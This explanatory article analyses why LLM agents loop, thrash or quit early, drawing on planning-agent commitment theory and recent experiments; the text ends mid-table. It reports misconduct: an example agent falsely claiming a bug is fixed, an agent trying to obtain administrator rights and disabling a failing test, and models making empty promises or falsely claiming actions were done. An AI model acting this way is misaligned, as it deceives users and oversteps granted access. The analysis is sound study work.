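# Why LLM agents loop, thrash or quit: failures of commitment or limits of the model

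## What looping, thrashing and quitting look like in an LLM agent

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works on a task, such as repairing software, looking things up or carrying out research, by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. Agents can fail by repeating an action that has already failed, switching back and forth between plans, or stopping with the work unfinished and reporting success. These failures may occur because the agent does not stick to its goal, the model lacks an ability the task needs, or the software around the model is faulty.

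In this invented example, an online shop charges for shipping twice whenever a customer enters a discount code, and the owner asks an agent to find and fix the bug. The shop's code has forty automated tests, two of which fail because of the bug. The agent's job is to make all forty pass.

| Step | What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched the code for "shipping_fee" | No matches |
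| 2 | Opened the file checkout.py | The text of the file, which loads another file called pricing.py |
| 3 | Searched for "shipping_fee" | No matches |
| 4 | Searched for "shipping_fee" | No matches |
| 5 | Changed checkout.py to subtract one fee from discounted orders | Change saved |
| 6 | Ran the tests | 2 of 40 fail |
| 7 | Undid the change and wrote a new checkout function | Change saved |
| 8 | Ran the tests | 5 of 40 fail |
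| 9 | Deleted the new function and put the first change back | Change saved |
| 10 | Ran the tests | 2 of 40 fail |
| 11 | Sent the owner a message: the double charge is fixed | The run ended |

### How an agent works

The language model in this run produced only text. At step 1 it requested a search by writing a tool call, which is text in a fixed format. Other software ran the search, added the result to the text so far and passed it all back to the model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each time the model answers, it produces either another tool call, which the software carries out, or a message to the user, which ends the turn.

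Engineers call the software around the model the harness. According to Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, every agent harness must run the cycle of action and observation, give the model tools for seeing and changing something outside itself, manage what enters the model's input, and have at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the model obeys instructions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write an agent as $H[M]$, a harness $H$ wrapped around a model $M$. In this notation, the same model in another harness is a different agent, and it may behave differently.

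A run's trajectory is the full record of every action and its result. The table above shows a shortened trajectory. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to supply the history again each time, and that history grows with each step. But every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle in one call. Bolin notes that an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may use up this window.

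Harnesses for long tasks therefore compress the context by replacing older parts of the history with a summary. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes how the open-source agent OpenDev does this in stages. When the history fills 70 per cent of the window, the harness only logs a warning. At 80 per cent it starts to replace old tool results with short references, at 85 and 90 per cent it cuts more deeply, and at 99 per cent it has a language model summarise the conversation. The model no longer has access to anything the summary omits. If the harness had compressed the checkout run after step 2 and the summary had omitted the first search, the search at step 3 would have been a sensible first attempt given the context the model had.

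A run ends either because the agent stops or because it reaches a limit. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these endings in its test of coding agents, where the harness cuts a run off after eighty steps or after three replies in a row without a tool call. The harness in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) allows 25 model calls and 500,000 tokens in total, while some runs in *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) are capped at twenty hours. The context window can also be a limit if the harness can't compress the history.

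Some harnesses run a check before they accept an agent's decision to stop. OpenDev sends the agent back to work if its to-do list still has open items, and the document-editing harness rejects a finish signal from an agent that has not yet written anything. These checks catch an agent that has done nothing or whose list accurately shows unfinished work, but they do not show whether the work is correct. In the basic Codex cycle, the message at step 11 would have ended the turn whether or not the tests passed. Zhang and colleagues therefore record separately whether a run ended normally and whether it solved the task.

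### Four ways for a run to go wrong

An agent loops when it repeats an earlier action and gets the same result, so it learns nothing from the repetition. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule that a program can apply to any trajectory. Each step $t$ has a signature $x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$, where $a_t$ is the tool call, $o_t$ is its result, and $\kappa$ removes formatting differences. Step $t$ is a looping action if $x_t = x_i for some earlier step $i$. In the paper's example, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it had found as visited, so it received the same coordinates each time.

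Other rules use different criteria, and they flag different steps even in a run of eleven. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts a repeated call only when it occurs with the same arguments at least three times in a row. OpenDev checks the last twenty calls and intervenes when any one of them appears three times, regardless of the results. In the checkout run, the *DeLoop* rule flags the searches at steps 3 and 4, and also the test run at step 10, which repeats the result of step 6. The three-in-a-row rule flags nothing, because the agent opened a file between its first search and the other two. OpenDev's rule flags the third search, but it would also block the third test run, even though careful programmers rerun tests after changing the code.

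The word "thrashing" predates language models. *Thrashing* (Denning, 1968) applied it to computers that run several programs at once. Such a computer divides its memory into pages and stores those that do not fit in main memory on a slow disk or drum. When the programs together need more pages than main memory holds, each one pushes out pages that another is about to use, and the processors sit idle while the machine fetches them back. Adding one program to a full machine can be enough to make its performance collapse. Denning attributed the problem to slow storage and to designers who tried to make a small memory do the work of a large one, disagreeing with people who blamed the programs.

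In an agent, thrashing means switching between plans, or undoing one's own work, without making net progress. *IDE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, describes an agent that "ping-pongs" between alternative fixes or keeps rewriting the same stretch of code. This only loosely resembles thrashing in Denning's machines, because the agent is busy and gets nowhere but need not be short of memory. Not every reversal is thrashing. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) records an agent that changed a file at step 14, ran into a series of failing tests and restored the original at step 17, and a human programmer might well have done the same. The checkout agent's reversal was worse because it went back to a change that had already failed to help, and nothing it had read in the meantime gave it a reason to expect a better result.

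Early quitting, or goal abandonment, is ending a run by choice while required work remains and could still be done. A run that hits its step limit does not qualify, and neither does one that stops because nothing more is possible. The checkout agent quit early at step 11, when two tests still failed and it had never opened pricing.py. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which an agent running on qwen3.7-max had a research task with several stages, from the first idea to a quantitative test. It stopped after about 65 seconds with the message "Ready for your next instruction." It had written down a hypothesis and what would refute it, but no experiment code. This agent described what it had done, whereas the checkout agent falsely claimed success. The false claim is a separate fault, and early quitting can occur without it.

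Over-persistence is the opposite error, in which the agent continues after its own observations show that it cannot succeed alone. *Knowing When to Stop*, by Chen and colleagues, describes an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash that had to repair a program in a folder it could read but not change. Within five steps, the agent had been blocked from editing the program, found that the administrator's account owned the folder, and been blocked from changing the permissions. From then on, only a person with higher privileges could help. The agent kept retrying, tried to obtain administrator rights, disabled the failing test, and stopped when its budget ran out.

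The agent did not over-persist in the checkout run, because nothing it read there showed that the task was beyond it. If the shop's files had been locked in the same way, the agent would have been right to stop, provided it reported the lock and asked for help. The number of steps is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent stopped at the right time, and one has to know what it had found out by then. Telling an agent never to give up may keep it from quitting early but make it over-persist instead.

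### Three explanations for the same run

Suppose someone shows the model behind the checkout agent the same files in the same state and asks where the shipping fee comes from, and it opens pricing.py at once. Then the agent was able to continue when it quit. It also had good reason to think the job was unfinished, because the last thing it read before its closing message was that two tests fail. Quitting would therefore be a commitment failure. In the theory of planning agents, commitment means keeping a goal until the agent believes it is achieved, impossible or no longer wanted. A commitment failure is dropping or keeping a goal against what the agent has reason to believe, although it could act otherwise. The switching at steps 7 and 9 fits the same account, because the agent gave up each plan for reaching the goal before it had found out why the tests failed.

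Suppose instead that the model cannot follow a calculation from one file into another. Its only method was to search for a word, and when that failed it could only guess, so it switched back and forth between guesses. The closing message may then mean only that the model could not tell whether the two failing tests were related to its task. This is a capability failure. It is also a capability failure if the model can trace the calculation in a fresh session but not with ten steps of searches and failed changes in its context, because it cannot do the step under the conditions of the run. In such cases capability is hard to separate from commitment, since whether the agent "could have acted otherwise" depends on how much of its situation one holds fixed.

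A harness fault would explain the table just as well. The search tool may have looked only in the top folder and returned "No matches" with no mention of the folders it skipped. The harness may have cut the test results down to a count, so the model never saw which tests failed or why. Real harnesses do shorten results like this to save space. According to Bui, OpenDev shortens the result of a file read to a line giving the file's length. If the agent needs the text again, it has to reopen the file, which can look exactly like a loop in a trajectory. In other cases, the program itself causes the repetition. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes agent software that keeps triggering costly actions because its code sets no effective limit on them.

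Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a fault of this kind in the spring of 2026, when users complained that the model's answers were getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces part of the trouble to a change made on 26 March. The change was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made the software clear it again on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier actions. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool, which made the model itself seem worse. Anthropic's engineers took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April with a new version of the software.

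What the shop owner should do next depends on which explanation is true. If the model cannot trace the calculation, the owner needs a better model or a smaller task. If it can trace the calculation but stops anyway, a more capable model might stop just as early, and its developer would have to train it differently, for instance by rewarding it more for passing tests than for ending with a confident message. If the search tool hides half of the project, someone has to fix the tool. Training the model to cope with the broken tool would be expensive and might teach it habits that cause problems in a harness where the search works.

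More than one explanation can be true of the same run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes chains of failures, as when out-of-date search results lead to a plausible but wrong plan, which the agent then carries out faithfully. Zhang and colleagues add that an interface one model handles easily may be hard for another, so the fault can lie in the pairing of model and harness. The table's eleven rows are not enough to tell which explanations apply. To find out, someone has to change the model, the harness or the history while leaving the rest alone, and see whether the failure recurs.

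## Theory: what it means for an agent to be committed

Calling a failed run a failure of commitment requires an account of what a committed agent would have done instead. Philosophers and computer scientists developed one around 1990 for planning programs that stored beliefs, goals and plans as separate data.

### Why an agent with limited time needs intentions

Deciding takes time, so an agent that tries to work out the best action afresh at every moment may finish after the facts it relied on have changed. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, designed a rational agent around this problem, which an agent with unlimited computing power would not face.

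Their solution comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention, in which an intention settles a question so that the agent can stop asking it. Someone who intends to go to this afternoon's meeting no longer weighs whether to go. She works out how to get there and ignores options that would make her miss it. An intention saves this effort only if it is fairly stable, and Bratman's later essay *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) counts stability over time among the norms of rational planning.

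In the 1988 design, a filter discards any new option that conflicts with the agent's plans before the agent weighs it, unless the option meets an override condition set by the designer. An override makes the agent reconsider its plan, but it may still keep it. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when a conflicting option makes it reconsider, and bold when it keeps to its plan without reconsidering.

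Their example is Rosie, a repair robot that sets out to fix a computer display and brings a new picture tube, expecting the old one to have burned out. If Rosie finds that someone has just turned the contrast down, reconsidering the plan is worthwhile, because turning it back up takes almost no effort. If the old tube turns out to be repairable, Rosie may weigh repair against replacement at length and correctly conclude that repair is slightly better, yet spend more time deciding than the better choice saves. Ignoring a slightly better option can therefore be the right policy. They also argue that no override condition gets every case right, because reducing pointless reconsideration makes the agent miss more good opportunities.

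### The persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, made the idea precise by stating when an agent may drop a goal. Their central concept is the persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

$$\mathrm{PGOAL}(x,p) \equiv \mathrm{GOAL}(x,\mathrm{LATER}\,p) \wedge \mathrm{BEL}(x,\neg p) \wedge \mathrm{BEFORE}\big(\mathrm{BEL}(x,p) \vee \mathrm{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p),\ \neg\mathrm{GOAL}(x,\mathrm{LATER}\,p)\big)$$

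Here $x$ is the agent and $p$ is what it wants to bring about. The first part means that $x$ has the goal that $p$ is false now and will be true later. The second part means that $x$ believes $p$ is not yet true. In the third part, $\Box\neg p$ means that $p$ will never be true, and $\mathrm{BEFORE}(a,b)$ means that if $b$ ever happens, $a$ happens first. So before $x$ gives up the goal, it must come to believe that $p$ is true or that $p$ will never be true.

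In the checkout run, $p$ is that all forty tests pass. If the agent believed what it had read, neither condition for dropping the goal held when it stopped at step 11.

Cohen and Levesque also define a relativized version, in which the agent holds the goal relative to a further condition $q$, such as its reason for wanting $p$. The agent may then also drop the goal when it believes $q$ is false. If the shop owner stopped offering discount codes halfway through the run, an agent with a relativized goal could abandon the repair even though it was still possible.

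Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, objects that even this version makes goals too hard to drop. Joe intends to go to Mars, then realises that he does not want to do the training. The definition does not release him, because he could still make the trip and still get what he wanted from it, a place in the history books. Letting agents drop goals that take too much effort would reduce the rule to keeping an intention for as long as it is worth keeping. The agent would then have to recalculate the intention's worth at every moment, which is the work that intentions were supposed to save. Singh proposes instead that the agent decide at the start how much effort the goal deserves, and reconsider only when it has used well over that amount. A step limit in a harness has a similar effect, except that the harness's designer chooses it and may not know what a particular goal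 is worth.

The definition also leaves open how the agent pursues its goal, so an agent could repeat the same failed search forever and still have a persistent goal. Creel and colleagues offer a way to tell sensible repetition from a loop, although they were solving a different problem. Singh had noticed that, in the original theory, an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because it cannot aim to have done what it has just done. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each action to an expected outcome. A lumberjack who swings the axe again intends to deepen the cut. Similarly, an agent that reruns the tests after changing the code may get a different result. When the agent in the checkout run repeated its searches, it had no new outcome to aim for, unless it had lost track of the earlier ones.

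### Three strategies for keeping an intention

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as separate from belief and goals, whereas Cohen and Levesque had defined it in terms of those two. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) This lets Rao and Georgeff describe agents that have the same intention but differ in how readily they give it up.

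| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until | Condition for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes that $p$ is true | $\mathrm{BEL}(p)$ |
| Single-minded | It believes that $p$ is true, or no longer believes that $p$ is achievable | $\mathrm{BEL}(p) \vee \neg\mathrm{BEL}(\mathrm{optional}\,\Diamond p)$ |
| Open-minded | It believes that $p$ is true, or no longer has $p$ as a goal | $\mathrm{BEL}(p) \vee \neg\mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{optional}\,\Diamond p)$ |

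The expression $\mathrm{optional}\,\Diamond p$ means that $p$ eventually comes true in at least one possible future. Rao and Georgeff match the single-minded strategy to Cohen and Levesque's basic version and the open-minded strategy to the relativized one, if the agent's beliefs are true. The formulas differ when the agent is unsure. A single-minded agent may stop once it no longer believes that success is possible, whereas Cohen and Levesque's agent must believe that success is impossible before it may stop. An LLM agent that stops because it doubts that it can finish could therefore satisfy the single-minded condition but violate Cohen and Levesque's.

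An agent can be committed to an end, such as passing the tests, or to a means, such as a particular change to checkout.py. Rao and Georgeff are interested in agents that keep an open mind about ends but are single-minded about means. Singh disagrees, arguing that a rational agent should not be more committed to its means than to its ends. The distinction helps explain thrashing, because an agent that switches between repairs may stay committed to passing the tests but abandon each repair before finding out whether it works.

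Rao and Georgeff prove that a single-minded agent eventually comes to believe that it has reached its goal, provided that it does only what it intends to do and keeps its beliefs about the goal from one action to the next. The proof also assumes that no intention lasts forever. If the agent's beliefs about the goal are also true, it does reach the goal. A harness that compresses the history can break the condition about keeping beliefs by deleting what the agent had found out, so the agent may fail however strongly it is committed.

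### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

How often an agent should reconsider is partly an empirical question, and researchers studied it in a simulated world called Tileworld. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a robot on a grid that scores points by pushing tiles into holes while objects appear and disappear. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend on the environment, and they could adjust both the robot and its world to test this.

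Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of Tileworld without tiles, in which the agent filled a hole by walking to it. They compared three kinds of agent. The bold agent replanned only after carrying out its whole plan, the normal agent after four steps, and the cautious agent after every step. Planning took simulated time, and they varied both how much it took and how fast the world changed.

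A bold agent saves planning time but may walk towards a hole that no longer exists. A cautious agent notices such changes sooner and pays for a new plan each time it checks, so caution becomes more expensive as planning becomes slower. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, reviews the results: bold agents did best when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. (Cariani would rather call the bold agents "stubborn".)

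Kinny and Georgeff then let the bold agent replan when its target hole vanished, and it beat the more cautious agents at every speed of change. It now kept its plan until it had filled the hole or the hole had gone, which is close to the rule for a persistent goal. The cautious agent's advantage in a fast-changing world had evidently come mostly from noticing that a target was gone. A single well-chosen trigger let the bold agent do the same without constantly replanning.

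In 1994, Pollack repeated and extended the work with a more complex Tileworld in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. The experiment tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 speeds of change, running each combination 51 times. The most committed agent significantly outscored the least committed one at every speed except the slowest and the fastest. In the slowest world there was often time for everything, and in the fastest both agents failed at nearly every task. Between these extremes, the advantage of commitment first grew and then shrank as the world sped up. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. In a faster world, an agent loses more by spending time thinking, but it also loses more with each missed opportunity.

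The Tileworld agents could see which holes existed without spending any time looking. An LLM agent often has to infer from an error message or a failed test that its target is gone, and it may infer wrongly. The results therefore support combining persistence with a reliable trigger for reconsidering, but they do not show that an LLM agent will recognise the trigger.

### When reconsidering is worth its cost

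Kinny and Georgeff's agents followed rules for reconsidering their intentions that the experimenters fixed in advance. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge let the agent decide whether to reconsider while it runs. In their control loop, the agent observes the world, updates its beliefs and then calls a function that makes this decision. If the function returns no, the agent carries out the next action in its plan. Ideally, the function returns yes only when deliberation would change the agent's intentions.

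To approximate this, Schut and Wooldridge treat deliberation as one more action, with a value of its own:

$$\hat{U}(d) = \text{estimated benefit of } d - \text{time cost of } d$$

Here $d$ is a round of deliberation, and its benefit is the improvement the agent expects over taking its next planned step. The agent deliberates when the result is positive. In their 2001 experiments, this agent outperformed agents with fixed policies. But it had to know in advance how its environment tends to change, which the researchers concede is a demanding assumption.

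Cariani points out that a test for whether to deliberate has to take much less work than deliberation itself, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. Accurately estimating the value of a new decision can take nearly as much work as making it. Cariani suggests using signs that the agent can check with almost no effort, and reopening a decision when a rival option looks good enough on one of them.

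An LLM agent's harness calls the model after every action, and the model can reconsider any decision on each call. In that respect the agent resembles Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agent, although the model may continue a plan already written in its history. If it does reconsider its decisions at every step, a rule outside the model that takes little compute to check, such as replanning only after a failed test, could save effort and reduce thrashing.

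### Applying the definition to a failed run

Whether an agent broke its commitment depends on what it believed when it stopped or carried on. In the table, the goal is to bring about $p$.

| What the agent believes | If it stops | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ is not yet true but achievable | Under-commitment | Appropriate persistence |
| $p$ is already true | Appropriate stopping | Over-commitment |
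| $p$ is impossible | Appropriate stopping | Over-commitment |
| $p$ may or may not be achievable | Allowed by the single-minded strategy, but not by Cohen and Levesque | Allowed by both |

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent cannot over-commit, because it can only choose futures that it believes possible. A real agent, however, can act as if it were still pursuing a goal that it has described as hopeless. The agent that kept trying to repair a program in a locked folder may be an example. That depends on how its goal is stated, because the agent could not repair the program alone but could still have got it repaired with an administrator's help.

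An agent can loop because it believes something false. The agent that kept finding the same server had never marked it as visited. If it took the server for a new one each time, it was pursuing its goal reasonably given that belief, and stronger commitment would only have prolonged the loop. Belief is not the problem when an agent writes that a search has failed and will fail again, and then repeats it. That agent may be over-committed to that method or unable to think of another.

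The message that ended the checkout run is ambiguous in the same way. If the agent believed that the bug was gone, it stopped for an acceptable reason, and its fault was the false belief. Quitting was a failure of commitment only if the agent believed that required tests still failed. An investigator could restore the history up to step 10 and ask the model whether the work was finished. A clear "no" would be only indirect evidence of under-commitment, because the question might prompt the model to check something it had overlooked.

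A language model can have a test result in its context without drawing the obvious conclusion from it, so finding the relevant fact in the agent's input is not enough to show that the agent believes the conclusion. The logics of this period do not allow for this gap, because they assume that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, a simplification that Rao and Georgeff acknowledge as the problem of logical omniscience. If the model cannot draw the conclusion under the conditions of the run, the failure is one of capability.

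### Can an agent made of text have intentions?

One might object that none of this applies to LLM agents. The older programs stored intentions separately and had code that used them, while a language model has only the text in its input. The sentence "I will fix pricing.py next" may shape the model's next action, but nothing forces the model to act on it, and the sentence can disappear when the harness compresses the history.

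The classical theory does not require a separate store, though. Cohen and Levesque define intention through beliefs and goals and how they persist over time. Cariani goes further and argues that for artificial agents it hardly matters whether intentions are made of beliefs and desires, as long as they play a distinct role in the agent's design. By this standard, an LLM agent has an intention if something in it keeps a decision in force, steers later choices towards carrying it out, and drops it for the right reasons.

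The harness can fill part of that role. OpenDev checks the to-do list and keeps the agent working while items remain open, and other software stores goals as a stack. But Fan and Lan (2026) warn in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* that a stored intention may not control behaviour. They distinguish systems that only record an intention from those in which a specific event automatically triggers the intended action. They find that modern agents have reproduced many older mechanisms but do not yet combine lasting intentions with rules for reconsidering them and the ability to change the method in use.

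The model's behaviour can supply the role too. Suppose an agent keeps returning to its goal after interruptions, tries another method when one fails, and stops when it learns the goal is impossible. Calling it committed then helps predict what it will do, wherever the intention is stored. If it holds to the goal only while a reminder is in its context, the commitment belongs to the model and the harness together. The objection therefore does not rule out intentions in LLM agents, but it makes it risky to infer one from a single sentence in a trajectory.

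An agent can promise a user something that it has no means of doing. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies commitment in the sense of an obligation to someone else, as when an assistant says that it will remind the user tomorrow. The promise is empty if nothing in the agent's tools or harness can make the reminder happen. One can check this from the agent's set-up, without knowing what the model believes.

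Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests for later action, such as reminders and callbacks, in five set-ups with different tools. With no tools and no information about when the agent would run again, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9 per cent of responses. Most of these failures were empty promises, and the rest were false claims that the action was already done. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, failed in 4.4 per cent. It mostly avoided failure by explaining that it could not do what the user asked. The exact rates are less certain than the large gap, because an automated checker that used GPT-6.1 Sol itself labelled the responses and tended to flag some acceptable ones. After allowing for this, the researchers still put the smaller models' failure rate at 31.5 per cent or more.

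Models did not always keep their promises, even when they had a suitable tool. The smaller models, when given a scheduler, failed to call it for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed it, excluding replies that mainly asked for details. Telling these models when they could run cut their failure rate to 25 per cent without tools, but did not change it with a scheduler. Directly instructing them to use the scheduler or decline lowered failures in the scheduler set-up by 4.4 percentage points, but raised refusals of requests they could have fulfilled by 8.8 points. When the checker sent faulty replies back for rewriting, failures fell by 12.5 points and such refusals rose by only 0.8. The rewritten replies were more honest, but the models still did not schedule the missing reminders.

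## Controlled experiments: repeated actions and accumulated errors

An agent can fail a long task without giving up its goal, because small mistakes add up. Blaming a failed run on weak commitment therefore requires knowing how far the model gets when it already has a plan and only needs to carry it out.

### How small error rates limit a long run

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with a calculation. They assume that a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The model then completes $H$ steps with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon length, the number of steps the model can complete with probability $s$:

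$$p^H = s \;\Rightarrow\; H \ln p = \ln s \;\Rightarrow\; H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s = 0.5$, a model that gets 99 per cent of its steps right has a horizon of about $-0.693 / -0.01005$, or 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, the horizon is 693 steps. The second model can handle tasks ten times as long, though the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

Both assumptions can fail for real agents. An agent that runs tests may notice and repair a mistake, which lengthens its horizon. Its accuracy may also change during the run, and Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to test this.

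In one experiment, models received a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt supplied both the knowledge and the plan, so any failure had to come from carrying out the plan. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

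Accuracy on single turns also fell as the run went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an early mistake carrying forward could not by itself explain the drop. The models were almost perfect when they only looked up numbers or only added them. The errors came from doing both while keeping the total up to date.

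### When a model's own errors lead to more errors

Accuracy might fall because the context gets longer, or because it contains the model's own mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no wrong answers in the context, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduces it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased.

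This second effect, called self-conditioning, is that a model makes more errors when its history already contains its own errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters almost overcame the effect of length but remained susceptible to self-conditioning. This may be because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

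Thinking models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering, did not show self-conditioning. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but this works only because the latest total contains all the information needed for the next turn, which is rarely true of an agent's task.

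The model in this experiment has no chance to drop its goal or switch plans. Its errors are capability failures, because it cannot do the step reliably under the conditions of the run, although it can do it at the start.

It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters for agents. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household chores in a text world). They admit that judging which steps were correct is subjective in these tasks. An agent's mistakes can also change its environment, and *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the planted histories had no environment behind them. If an agent has damaged a file, deleting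 the mistake from its history leaves the file damaged and the agent unaware of it.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found a similar tendency to repeat earlier output in programming. Small code models that saw their own failed program often wrote nearly the same program again, and they did better when they started afresh without seeing it. Having the model first explain what went wrong cut near-copies by about a third, but for the 1.5-billion-parameter model this still did worse than starting afresh. For the 7-billion-parameter model it only matched starting afresh, and it took 2.5 times as much output.

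### Recognising a duplicate and keeping count

To avoid redoing work, an agent has to recognise what it has already seen. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested this separately from the ability to keep a count. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, worked through a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, it wrote down how many it had processed, copied a code and added two numbers. If the code had come up before, it had to flag the record as a duplicate instead of processing it.

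The model's count was right at every step of all 20 runs, but its duplicate recognition got worse. The chance of a first error in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19 per cent per step in the first half to 1.1 per cent in the second. Duplicates of records 5 or 40 steps back were no harder to spot late in the run, but the model missed older ones more often, including 20 of 80 duplicates of records 150 steps back. It also flagged 39 new records as duplicates in the second half, against one in the first. In an agent, a missed duplicate could lead to a repeated search, and a false alarm could make it skip work it hasn't done.

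The count was easy to disrupt, however. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs. Listing the codes it had already seen made the model better at spotting duplicates but also made it lose count in every run. When Serval altered one of the model's past answers so that the count was ten too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Stating the correct count before every record corrected the model within two steps. But the experimenter supplied that count, and an agent working alone would have to get it from somewhere else.

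### Loops after context compression

*DeLoop*, by Chen and colleagues, studies the repeated actions themselves. Its main test, CodeGym, turns programming puzzles into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. As before, a looping action is a call that repeats an earlier one and gets the same result. The loop rate is the percentage of runs with at least one looping action, so a run with one repeat counts as much as a run with ten.

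Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 per cent of runs with its full history. In other runs, the harness compressed the history whenever it exceeded 4,096 tokens, keeping the task and the six latest messages and having the model summarise the rest. With compression, the loop rate rose to 57.3 per cent and success fell from 31.7 to 25.1 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose from 33.1 to 61.9 per cent on the tasks long enough to trigger compression. Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44 per cent of runs with or without compression.

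To find out why, Chen and colleagues rebuilt 300 histories from points after compression, made two versions of each, and had Qwen3-8B choose the next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the agent's latest completed call in 48.8 per cent of samples when the history omitted the record of that call, and in 3.3 per cent when the history included it.

The model could tell useless repeats from useful ones, though not reliably. At 150 points where the agent had looped, the model made the call 16.5 per cent of the time when its history included the full record of the earlier call, compared with 73.7 per cent before the call had ever run. Mentioning the call in the history did not cause this drop by itself. With only a note that the model had proposed the call but not run it, the rate was 73.9 per cent. At points where the call had previously returned a different result, so that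 trying again made sense, the model repeated it 51.7 per cent of the time.

It is reasonable for an agent to repeat a search if it has lost the record of it, but lost records explain only some of the loops. In 25.2 per cent of compressed runs, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word, close to the 29.0 per cent of runs that looped with the full history. The model may have overlooked the record, which would be a capability failure, or it may have stuck to a method despite evidence that it was useless. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, because nobody asked the model how it interpreted the record.

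Keeping better records barely reduced looping. The loop rate was 52.0 per cent when the summary included a trace of every call, and 62.7 per cent with a ledger of past actions, which was higher than with an ordinary summary. Serval's reminder may have worked better because it gave the model the one number it needed next, whereas with a ledger the model has to search for a match. Recording failures might even encourage repetition. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* cites an experiment in which an agent repeated a failed call more often once its history included the call and its error.

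### Training a model on its own loops

Since changing the records did so little, Chen and colleagues changed the model. Their method, also called DeLoop, searches the agent's own runs for looping actions and pairs each one with the next action that was different and did not loop. In the server-counting example, the rejected action is the repeated search and the preferred one is marking the server as visited. The pairs can be built without knowing whether a run succeeded, and 82.6 per cent came from failed runs.

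The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the history before the looping action $y^-$, and $y^+$ is the preferred action. The model being trained assigns probabilities $\pi_\theta$, and the original model assigns $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The logistic function is $\sigma$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The loss shrinks as the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the looping one.

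The table compares DeLoop with the alternatives for Qwen3-8B. Every row except the first uses compression.

| Method | Loop rate (%) | Success (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no compression | 29.0 | 31.7 | 12.23 |
| Ordinary summary | 57.3 | 25.1 | 15.00 |
| **Other ways of keeping the history** | | | |
| Summary with a trace of past calls | 52.0 | 25.0 | 14.21 |
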